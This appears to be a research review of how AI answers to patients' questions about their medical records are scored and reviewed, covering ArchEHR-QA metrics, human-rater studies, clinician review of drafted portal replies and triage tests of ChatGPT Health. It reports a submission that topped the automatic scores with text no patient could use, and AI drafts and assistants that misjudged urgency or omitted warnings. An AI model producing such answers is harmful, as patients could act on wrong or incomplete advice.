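"Keep taking warfarin until your blood test" reverses the reference's instruction, but it scores 86% because the two texts have seven words each and share six. "Have no more warfarin before we check your blood" is correct but scores 38% because it shares only three words with the reference. AlignScore might penalize the reversal, but it is only one of six measures in the average.

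The team WisPerMed had the best relevance score in 2026, 36.3%, and the sixth-place team scored only 1.8 points lower. WisPerMed came twelfth at selecting evidence, so a high rank for wording doesn't reliably show that a system finds the right facts. The top score may not be poor, because clinicians can word a good answer in many ways and each case has only one reference answer. Scoring a second clinician's answers against the first clinician's would show how high a score is realistic.

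### How the reference changed the winner

Soni and colleagues scored the 2025 systems twice, first against a reference that combined the patient's message, the clinician's question and the essential note sentences, and then against the clinician's answer. They had revised the sentence labels before the second scoring, so the citation scores changed too.

The team DMIS Lab won under the first method and came 19th of 24 under the second.

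| DMIS Lab's result | Compared with questions and note sentences | Compared with clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 92.4% | 9.2% |
| Relevance | 48.8% (1st) | 15.4% (24th) |
| Strict citation F1 | 58.6% (4th) | 52.8% (8th) |
| Overall | 53.7% (1st) | 34.1% (19th) |

The overall score fell by 19.6 points, and 16.7 of those came from relevance, so revised labels account for only a small part of the fall.

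*DMIS Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Hwang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which o3 wrote medical background on the question. Several copies of GPT-4.1 then took the roles of medical experts and chose the essential sentences. Another copy combined their judgements and wrote an answer with citations.

The system kept only the citations from that answer, and the team submitted a reply that joined the patient's message, the clinician's question and the cited note sentences. The organisers had built the reference from the same three sources. On the development cases, this format scored 52.9% for relevance and a summary of the same note sentences scored 31.7%, so Hwang and colleagues chose the joined text.

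DMIS Lab's submitted text may have contained very little of the note. The average patient message in the test set is 92 words long, already over the limit. Soni and Demner-Fushman report in their later study of these systems that every system's answers were under 75 words. If the scored text stopped at the limit, many of the lab's replies contained only the patient's message.

The development scores fit this explanation. The average reference there would have about 190 words, and an exact 75-word extract from it would have a ROUGE-L of about 57%, close to the 53.6% that Hwang and colleagues report. The fault was in the measure, which gave its highest score to a text no patient could use. The scoring method was public, and the team described openly what it did.

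The change of reference helped other teams. FK rose from 13th to second overall, partly because it had the highest relevance score when answers were compared with a clinician's.

Relevance scores can also favour answers that simply copy sentences from the notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman compared this copying method, which uses no language model, with nine combinations of model and prompt. When answers were scored against the note sentences and questions, copying scored 45.0% for relevance and the best model scored 33.4%. When they were scored against clinicians' answers, copying fell to 30.3%, lower than eight of the nine combinations. The researchers attribute copying's lead in the first comparison to the measures' bias towards shared words.

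### The study with human raters

Soni and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that automatic scores may miss much of what makes an answer good, and planned a human evaluation. Soni and Demner-Fushman then carried one out on 28 systems, including 24 competition entries and four baselines that used Llama 4 or Mixtral. Each system answered the same 100 questions, producing 2,800 answers in all.

Twenty-six medical students rated the answers. A physician reviewed each student's ratings of their first five answers and corrected misunderstandings. Three students then independently rated each answer on three criteria, giving 25,200 judgements.

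| Criterion | Labels and their shares | All three raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the question? | Yes 45.5%, partially 31.4%, no 23.1% | 40.2% | 0.35 |
| Does it use evidence from the note? | Yes 82.6%, no 10.0%, refuted by the note 7.3% | 66.0% | 0.22 |
| Does it use general knowledge? | Yes 27.3%, no 68.9%, conflicting or incorrect 3.8% | 45.0% | 0.16 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and it can be low even when raters often agree. On evidence, two raters gave the same label 76.5% of the time. But "yes" was so common that raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 69.8% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

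(76.5 − 69.8) ÷ (100 − 69.8) = 0.22

The imbalance does lower kappa, as Soni and Demner-Fushman point out, but the raters still disagreed about contradictions, the label that matters most for safety. The student raters marked a contradiction 615 times, yet at least two of the three marked one in only 101 answers. Those answers account for at most 303 of the marks, so in at least 312 cases one student saw a contradiction and the other two did not.

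The share of answers that contradict the note depends on how researchers combine the raters' votes. It was 3.6% by majority vote and 14.0% by MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each rater is. Nobody settled the disagreements afterwards, so the study cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. A rater who was alone in reporting a contradiction may have misread the note or noticed an error the others missed.

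### Which automatic scores match the raters

Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the 28 systems by their human ratings and by each automatic measure, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. They combined the human ratings in two ways, by adding up the scores and by using MACE. The table gives the range across both methods.

| Human criterion | Automatic measure | Compared with | Kendall's tau |
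|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Answers the question | AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Answers the question | BLEU | Note and question | −0.39 to −0.38 |
| Answers the question | SARI | Note and question | −0.43 to −0.40 |
| Uses evidence | SARI | Note and question | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Uses evidence | BLEU | Note and question | 0.31 to 0.44 |
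| Uses evidence | Citation F1 | Sentence labels | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Uses general knowledge | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Uses general knowledge | SARI | Note and question | −0.45 to −0.18 |

Several correlations between the automatic scores and the raters' judgments change sign depending on the criterion or the reference text. When the reference was the note, systems with higher SARI scores tended to use more evidence but were worse at answering the question. This may be because some systems repeated the note without explaining how it applied to the patient's question, which was the main reason for low ratings on answering the question. BERTScore's correlation changes sign only on that criterion, where its ranking agreed with the raters when the reference was a clinician's answer and disagreed when the reference was the note.

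Citation F1 matched the raters' judgments of how answers used evidence less well than SARI did. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest this is because nearly all the systems chose their citations before writing. Citation F1 would then mostly measure how well a system chose sentences, even if it used them poorly in its answer. They warn against treating a high citation score as proof that an answer uses its evidence.

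### Ranking systems and judging one answer

Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude from these results that automatic scores can rank systems, provided that clinicians have written reference answers. The best correlation with the raters on answering the question was BERTScore's tau of 0.56, which means that BERTScore and the raters put about 78% of the possible pairs of the 28 systems in the same order. That is accurate enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to choose between two good ones.

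The correlation may also be somewhat lower on new systems. The researchers compared many measures on the same 28 systems, so the best measure's lead was probably due in part to luck. Newer models may make different mistakes from those the measures detected in 2025.

Ranking systems correctly is much easier than judging one answer correctly. Each system's rank depends on 100 cases, so scores that are too high on some answers can offset scores that are too low on others. A patient receives only one answer, so its errors are not averaged out. Three human raters often disagreed about individual answers, yet a ranking based on one rating per answer was almost identical to the ranking based on all three (tau of 0.96 for whether the answer addressed the question).

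BERTScore needs a clinician's answer for comparison, and citation F1 needs expert labels. A patient portal has neither when a patient sends a new question, so these scores can help a hospital choose a system in advance but cannot check a reply before it goes out. A model judge can check a reply without a reference, though the judges tested on clinical notes missed most omissions.

Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend using automatic scores to compare systems and detect when one gets worse, and having experts review ambiguous or risky answers. They don't propose replacing human evaluation where safety is at stake. This division of work is sensible, but a hospital would still need a way to recognise the risky answers, because these scores don't identify them.

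The human study covers only systems from 2025. The CL4Health workshop hosted the 2026 competition, and its programme lists an overview by Soni and Demner-Fushman on 12 May 2026. However, no human evaluation of that year's answers appears to have been published, so the 2026 results are based on automatic scores.

### What the raters were not asked

An answer got a "yes" for using evidence if the note supported at least one of its assertions. An answer with one supported statement and three invented ones could get the same label as an answer with four supported statements. By majority vote, 88.3% of answers got a "yes". Most answers therefore used the note in some way, but the label doesn't measure how much of each answer the note supported.

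The definitions also overlap. Raters were to choose "refutes" if the note contradicted at least one assertion in an answer, but the note could also support another assertion in the same answer. Such an answer fits both labels as printed, which may explain some of the disagreement about contradictions. It would be clearer to ask separately whether the note supports every assertion and whether it contradicts any.

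None of the three criteria measures whether an answer could harm the patient or leaves out something important. An answer that only partly addresses the question can be rated "partially", but a complete answer can still omit a warning. The invented answer about pneumonia that left out the instruction to stop warfarin would get a "yes" both for answering the question and for using evidence. The ratings also don't separate contradictions by severity, so a wrong date for an x-ray counts the same as a wrong dose.

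A better form could ask raters what the patient might do after reading the answer and how serious the result could be. It could also list the instructions in the full note that still apply, because a rater who sees only a short excerpt may not know what is missing. Practising clinicians would be better qualified than students to make these judgements.

### Errors in the reference answers

A reference answer can itself cite the wrong sentence. In the antibiotics case, the clinician cites sentence 6 for the statement that the x-ray pointed to pneumonia. The note supports the statement in sentence 5, but sentence 6 records the treatment and the patient's improvement.

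If the key for the 2026 alignment subtask contains the same link, it penalises a system for being right.

| Statement in the clinician's answer | Clinician's citation | Correct source |
|---|---|---|
| She received antibiotics because of a lung infection | 5 | 5 |
| Her oxygen was low and staff ordered an x-ray | 5 | 5 |
| The x-ray pointed to pneumonia | 6 | 5 |
| Staff started intravenous antibiotics | 6 | 6 |
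| She improved right away | 6 | 6, except for "right away" |
| The antibiotics were necessary | None | None |

A system that linked every statement to its best source would match four of the clinician's five links. Its precision, recall and F1 would all be 80%, slightly below the winning average for 2026. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but only 1.7 points separated the first and fifth teams in that subtask, so a modest number of wrong links could change the ranking.

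The fifth statement shows a different weakness. Sentence 6 is the correct source for her improvement, so a system that cites it gets full marks even though the note does not support "right away". The subtask tests whether a system can find a statement's source and gives it no way to report that the two disagree.

Reference answers that go beyond the note also affect the scores for wording, because a system that learned from them could score higher by copying the clinicians' habit of adding a firm conclusion.

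These errors remained after a second review. Soni and Demner-Fushman report that the reviewer kept 81.3% of the clinicians' original words, not counting common words such as "the", so the review changed the answers substantially. A further check could test whether each answer sentence is fully supported by the note sentence it cites. Clinicians could then correct the links, remove claims that go beyond the note or label them as general knowledge, and rescore the systems to see whether the rankings change.

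## Clinician review and the patient's reading of the answer

In a hospital portal, an AI answer can be a draft that a clinician edits and sends. Patients can also connect their records to a consumer assistant and read its answers without clinician review. The invented reply about pneumonia leaves out the instruction to stop warfarin. A nurse reviewing that reply on the portal could add the instruction before sending it, but if the reply came from a consumer assistant, only the patient could notice the omission.

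### Early trials of drafted replies

Much of the evidence on drafts comes from GPT-4, which the electronic record software company Epic began using for portal messages in 2023. The model is now old, but the trials still help us understand how clinicians behave when they get a draft.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. The average reply took 260 seconds before the trial and 268 seconds during it, a difference well within chance. The 73 clinicians who completed both surveys reported less mental load and exhaustion, but the trial had no comparison group and the tool's novelty may have contributed.

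Those 268 seconds cover both reading and writing. A clinician working at that pace is unlikely to reread a long discharge summary to see what a draft has left out.

In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care doctors rated AI drafts and the replies staff had sent, without knowing which was which. The drafts averaged 91 words and the staff replies 65, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors rated the information in both about equally good. Among the replies rated poorly for information, those by staff were more often incomplete (62% against 33%), and the drafts were more often irrelevant (30% against 13%).

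Writing a reply by hand therefore does not guarantee that it is complete. But the researchers had excluded about a third of the messages they looked at, because nobody could judge the reply without laboratory values, medication names or other context. The excluded messages are the ones most like the questions in ArchEHR-QA.

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about unedited drafts. Six cancer doctors first replied to simulated patient messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), they judged that the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or failed to convey it. Errors of medical knowledge were less of a problem.

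### How newer drafts compare with clinicians' replies

Clinicians rate drafts from later models much more highly. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital systems' drafts to take less effort to edit. The study did not measure editing time or patient outcomes. A draft that seems to need little editing may also get less scrutiny.

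The time clinicians save by using AI drafts is still small or uncertain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. In a study at New York University, clinicians replied about 20 seconds (7%) faster with a draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but reviewing and editing the drafts could cancel the gain.

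*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares content in the most detail. It uses messages from a US hospital's portal, and the clinicians' replies in its three test sets averaged 53, 55 and 70 words. A 75-word answer is therefore slightly longer than a typical clinician's reply.

The replies differ more in content than in length. The table shows the share of replies that contain each kind of content. The models are three small open-weight ones, tested first with a minimal prompt and then after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

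| Content | Clinicians | Models, minimal prompt | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 25% |

Clinicians often ask for more information where an untrained model offers an assessment and a plan. An answer drawn only from notes has the same weakness, because the task does not allow follow-up questions. The woman who wrote about her husband's tablets also mentioned his fever. A nurse would probably ask how long he had had it and whether he was confused or drowsy, details that no discharge summary contains.

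Seegmiller and colleagues also used a program to estimate how much editing a draft would save, by matching each draft to the reply a clinician had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a prompt that listed the kinds of content above, among others. Its drafts supplied 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of the draft text was worth keeping. The researchers combine these two figures into a saving of about 26%.

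That result looks less poor when compared with a colleague's help. Treating one clinician's reply as a draft for another gave a saving of 24%. Clinicians evidently write quite different answers to the same message.

Clinicians also disagree about safety advice. Some told the researchers that a plan for worsening symptoms burdens patients more than it helps them. Two reviewers could therefore notice that the same draft lacks such a plan and disagree about whether to add one.

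### What reviewers catch

Reviewers catch many errors that are visible on the page. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Clinicians vary widely in how closely they review AI-written text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written visit notes unedited. The average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

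The nine eye surgeons in *Editing with AI* answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o (2024), and by instructing the model to revise its draft. When editing directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. They corrected plain errors, such as a claim that the operation involves no needle in the eye. But one surgeon kept the advice to wait a week before washing one's hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks.

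Even so, the drafts seem to have made the answers safer. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated 14 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 edited drafts and 5 drafts revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch were only about 90 characters long and were rated less complete. None of the questions required a patient's record, so the surgeons working from drafts could check them against what they already knew.

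People who trust a system can miss errors they would otherwise catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

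Grading an image is a different task from checking a message, so those percentages can't be applied to message review. According to the review, none of the studies it found directly tested whether fluent text makes the problem worse, though this is plausible. Seegmiller and colleagues cite 2025 work by Biro and colleagues on portal messages as part of the evidence that drafts may contain clinically significant errors and lower the standard of care.

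### Why a missing item survives review

Omissions are hard to spot in any text, and a draft makes them harder to spot because the reviewer doesn't have to recall what the patient needs to know, as someone writing from scratch does. One of the eye surgeons described always wondering "Am I forgetting something?" when there was no draft. With a draft, the surgeons concentrated on scanning the text, and they mostly cut or replaced material. They deleted material 39 times and added new content 14 times.

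The cancer doctors' replies followed a similar pattern. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the handwritten replies to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to state what the clinician would do next. After doctors edited the drafts, the replies were still closer in content to the drafts than to the handwritten replies. The edited replies averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for the handwritten replies.

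Doctors also agreed more on clinical content when they edited the model's drafts than when they wrote replies themselves (kappa 0.52 versus 0.10). Chen, Guevara and colleagues suggest that doctors were adopting the model's assessment as well as its wording. This is an improvement if the draft is right, but if the draft lacks an instruction to come in today, several doctors may leave it out when some of them would have included it in their own replies.

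Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, looked at which faulty drafts clinicians accept. They had a language model label the errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's portal, 132 of which clinicians had used. The drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, and those they rejected averaged 0.69.

| Error | Change in frequency in used drafts compared with rejected ones |
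|---|---|
| Incomplete response to the patient's question | −8.0 points |
| Another patient's data | −2.4 points |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 points |
| No advice on what to watch for and when to seek help | +0.4 points |
| Missed need for more urgent care | +1.1 points |

The increases are weak evidence, because 1.1 percentage points of 132 drafts is only one or two drafts, and the clinicians may have fixed the fault before sending the reply. The researchers' explanation is still convincing. To catch such an omission, a busy clinician has to look beyond the patient's message and go through a mental checklist without a prompt on the screen.

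The largest decrease in the table is also in a kind of omission, one that clinicians apparently did notice. The patient's message is in front of them, so they can see that the draft has not answered it, but the warfarin instruction is in a discharge summary that they may not have open. Clinicians can therefore be good at noticing an unanswered question but still miss that the draft left out something in the record.

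Keeping the draft to 75 words helps clinicians catch false statements, since there are fewer statements to check. It does little to help them catch omissions, because searching the record for missing information could easily take longer than the 20 seconds a draft saves.

### Assistants connected to the record

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users in the United States can connect their medical records to it and ask for health advice (Digital Health, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, 2026). OpenAI's dedicated space for this is called Health in ChatGPT (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The tool carries a disclaimer that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* calls puzzling for a product that uses medical records to generate advice.

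An assistant connected to a patient's record can combine the notes with general medical knowledge and whatever the patient types, so ArchEHR-QA scores can't predict how faithful its answers will be to the record. Before relying on such an assistant, a patient would need to know whether it marks which statements come from the record, whether it links to the source, and whether it read the whole record or only part of it.

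The main independent test covers the urgency of recommended care, not faithfulness to the notes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 study led by Ashwin Ramaswamy of Mount Sinai, used 60 clinician-written cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

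According to Digital Health, the assistant also made the opposite error, telling 64.8% of people who were safe that they should seek immediate care. Its suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones.

In one case of early respiratory failure, the assistant described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait, according to Digital Health Insights. An answer shortened to its conclusion would have given the patient the bad advice without the sentence that might have alarmed them. A careful reader or a second model could catch the contradiction in the full answer.

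Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes this as the first independent safety evaluation of OpenAI's tool. It was a stress test, so the 52% figure does not measure how often real users get bad advice. The 960 responses came from 60 cases, which makes them weaker evidence than responses to 960 separate cases would be. The cases were written descriptions, so the test also doesn't show whether a connected record would have made the advice better or worse. OpenAI may have improved the tool since.

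In a *Nature* study reported in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026), Google's health agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps.

Poor judgement of urgency was the main cause of both GPT-4's most harmful drafts in 2023 and ChatGPT Health's failures in 2026. Some doctors in the study by Small and colleagues also complained that drafts were insensitive to urgency. Answers drawn only from the notes risk the same problem, because the urgent part of a patient's message is often a new symptom that isn't in the notes yet.

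### What patients do with an answer

Patients generally like AI-written replies. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people. More than three-quarters were satisfied regardless of who wrote the reply, and they rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale. But when the researchers disclosed the author, satisfaction was lower for replies attributed to AI than for those attributed to a human.

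Patients may also want more than a short reply. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. Physicians' answers scored 2.4 and a model's scored 3.4. The patients also rated the model's answers as more complete, giving them 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for the physicians' answers.

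When patients rate an answer as complete, they mean that it left them with no obvious questions. They can't notice that a warning is missing if they have never heard of it. Pleasant wording is no better a guide to an answer's quality. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that replies rated higher for empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

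The same review found limited evidence from people who used such answers. Of 14 studies on communication between patients and doctors, 11 evaluated only the text. The ChatGPT Health test has the same limit, since it measured only what the assistant advised. Some people told to wait would have gone to hospital anyway, and others might have stayed at home even with the right advice.

Whether patients would open citations is also a matter of inference. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, people had been asked to check citations, and they did so slowly. A patient who trusts the hospital and feels unwell has less reason to make the effort. The survey of note readers by Bell and colleagues suggests that many patients can recognise a false statement about themselves, but they must already know the truth to do so.

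What patients type also affects the quality of the answer. Jordan Dale, a physician who leads on health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, explains in Benton (2026), *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, that answers go wrong when patients leave out context. He wants patients to show him the conversation. This safeguard takes little effort and lets the clinician see both what the patient asked and what they now believe. It only works if the patient has an appointment before acting on the answer.

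### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Links to the note help a reader check what an answer contains, but not what it leaves out. With another link to the full discharge instructions, the patient could find the warfarin warning, but only if she had some reason to open the link.

Stating plainly what the notes lack is more useful on a portal, where a clinician reviews the draft, than in a consumer assistant. In the bile-duct case, a draft stating that the notes do not explain the choice of ERCP would prompt the clinician to explain it, which they may well be able to do. A consumer assistant can only refer the patient to the doctor. The clinician can also catch the error if a draft wrongly says that something is missing from the notes, whereas a patient would probably believe it.

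The draft could also include a note, visible only to the reviewer, that lists the serious items the answer omits, such as "Left out: stop warfarin until the blood test on 16 March." The automated checks described earlier could produce this list. The clinician could then see each omission and accept or reject it in a few seconds. The argument for adding this note depends on the explanation of why reviewers miss omissions, and a trial with planted omissions would be a good way to test the note.

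Urgent messages need to reach a person even if the AI's answer is wrong. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends a clear escalation route for patient messages and considers triage by a model alone an improper use of drafting tools. This is advice, not a finding, but the ChatGPT Health results support it. Suppose a portal received 1,000 messages, 20 from people with emergencies and the rest from people who were safe. At the rates in that test, the assistant would miss about 10 of the emergencies and send about 635 of the other people for immediate care.

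Real rates would be different, so a hospital should measure them on its own messages before it uses a model to decide which patients wait. Until then, it could send any message that mentions a new or worsening symptom to a nurse before the system writes anything. That would include the wife's message about her husband's fever, even though her main question was about tablets.

Disclosing that AI wrote a reply measurably lowers patients' satisfaction. It is still worthwhile because a patient who knows that no clinician has read an answer has more reason to check it. On a portal, the label should distinguish a reply that a clinician reviewed from one sent automatically.

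Hospitals could also save time by closely reviewing only the riskier drafts, but they need a reliable way to identify them. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested a model for identifying them on 100 drafts that a physician had also checked. The model worked much better when it was given clinicians' answers to up to five similar messages.

| Result on 100 drafts | Without past replies | With past replies |
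|---|---|---|
| Physician's error labels that the model matched | 30 of 102 | 59 of 102 |
| Labels that the physician did not confirm | 102 | 75 |
| Drafts with at least one error, according to the model | 43 | 36 |

The physician found errors in 57 of the drafts. The better version flagged only 36 drafts, so at least 21 faulty ones would have gone through with a light review. A single physician decided what counted as an error, and others might have decided differently.

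Sorting replies by risk using only the patient's question would not be safe either, so the system has to use the record as well. A question about a finished course of antibiotics looks low-risk because the treatment is over and the patient has nothing to decide, but the record contains the instruction to stop warfarin.
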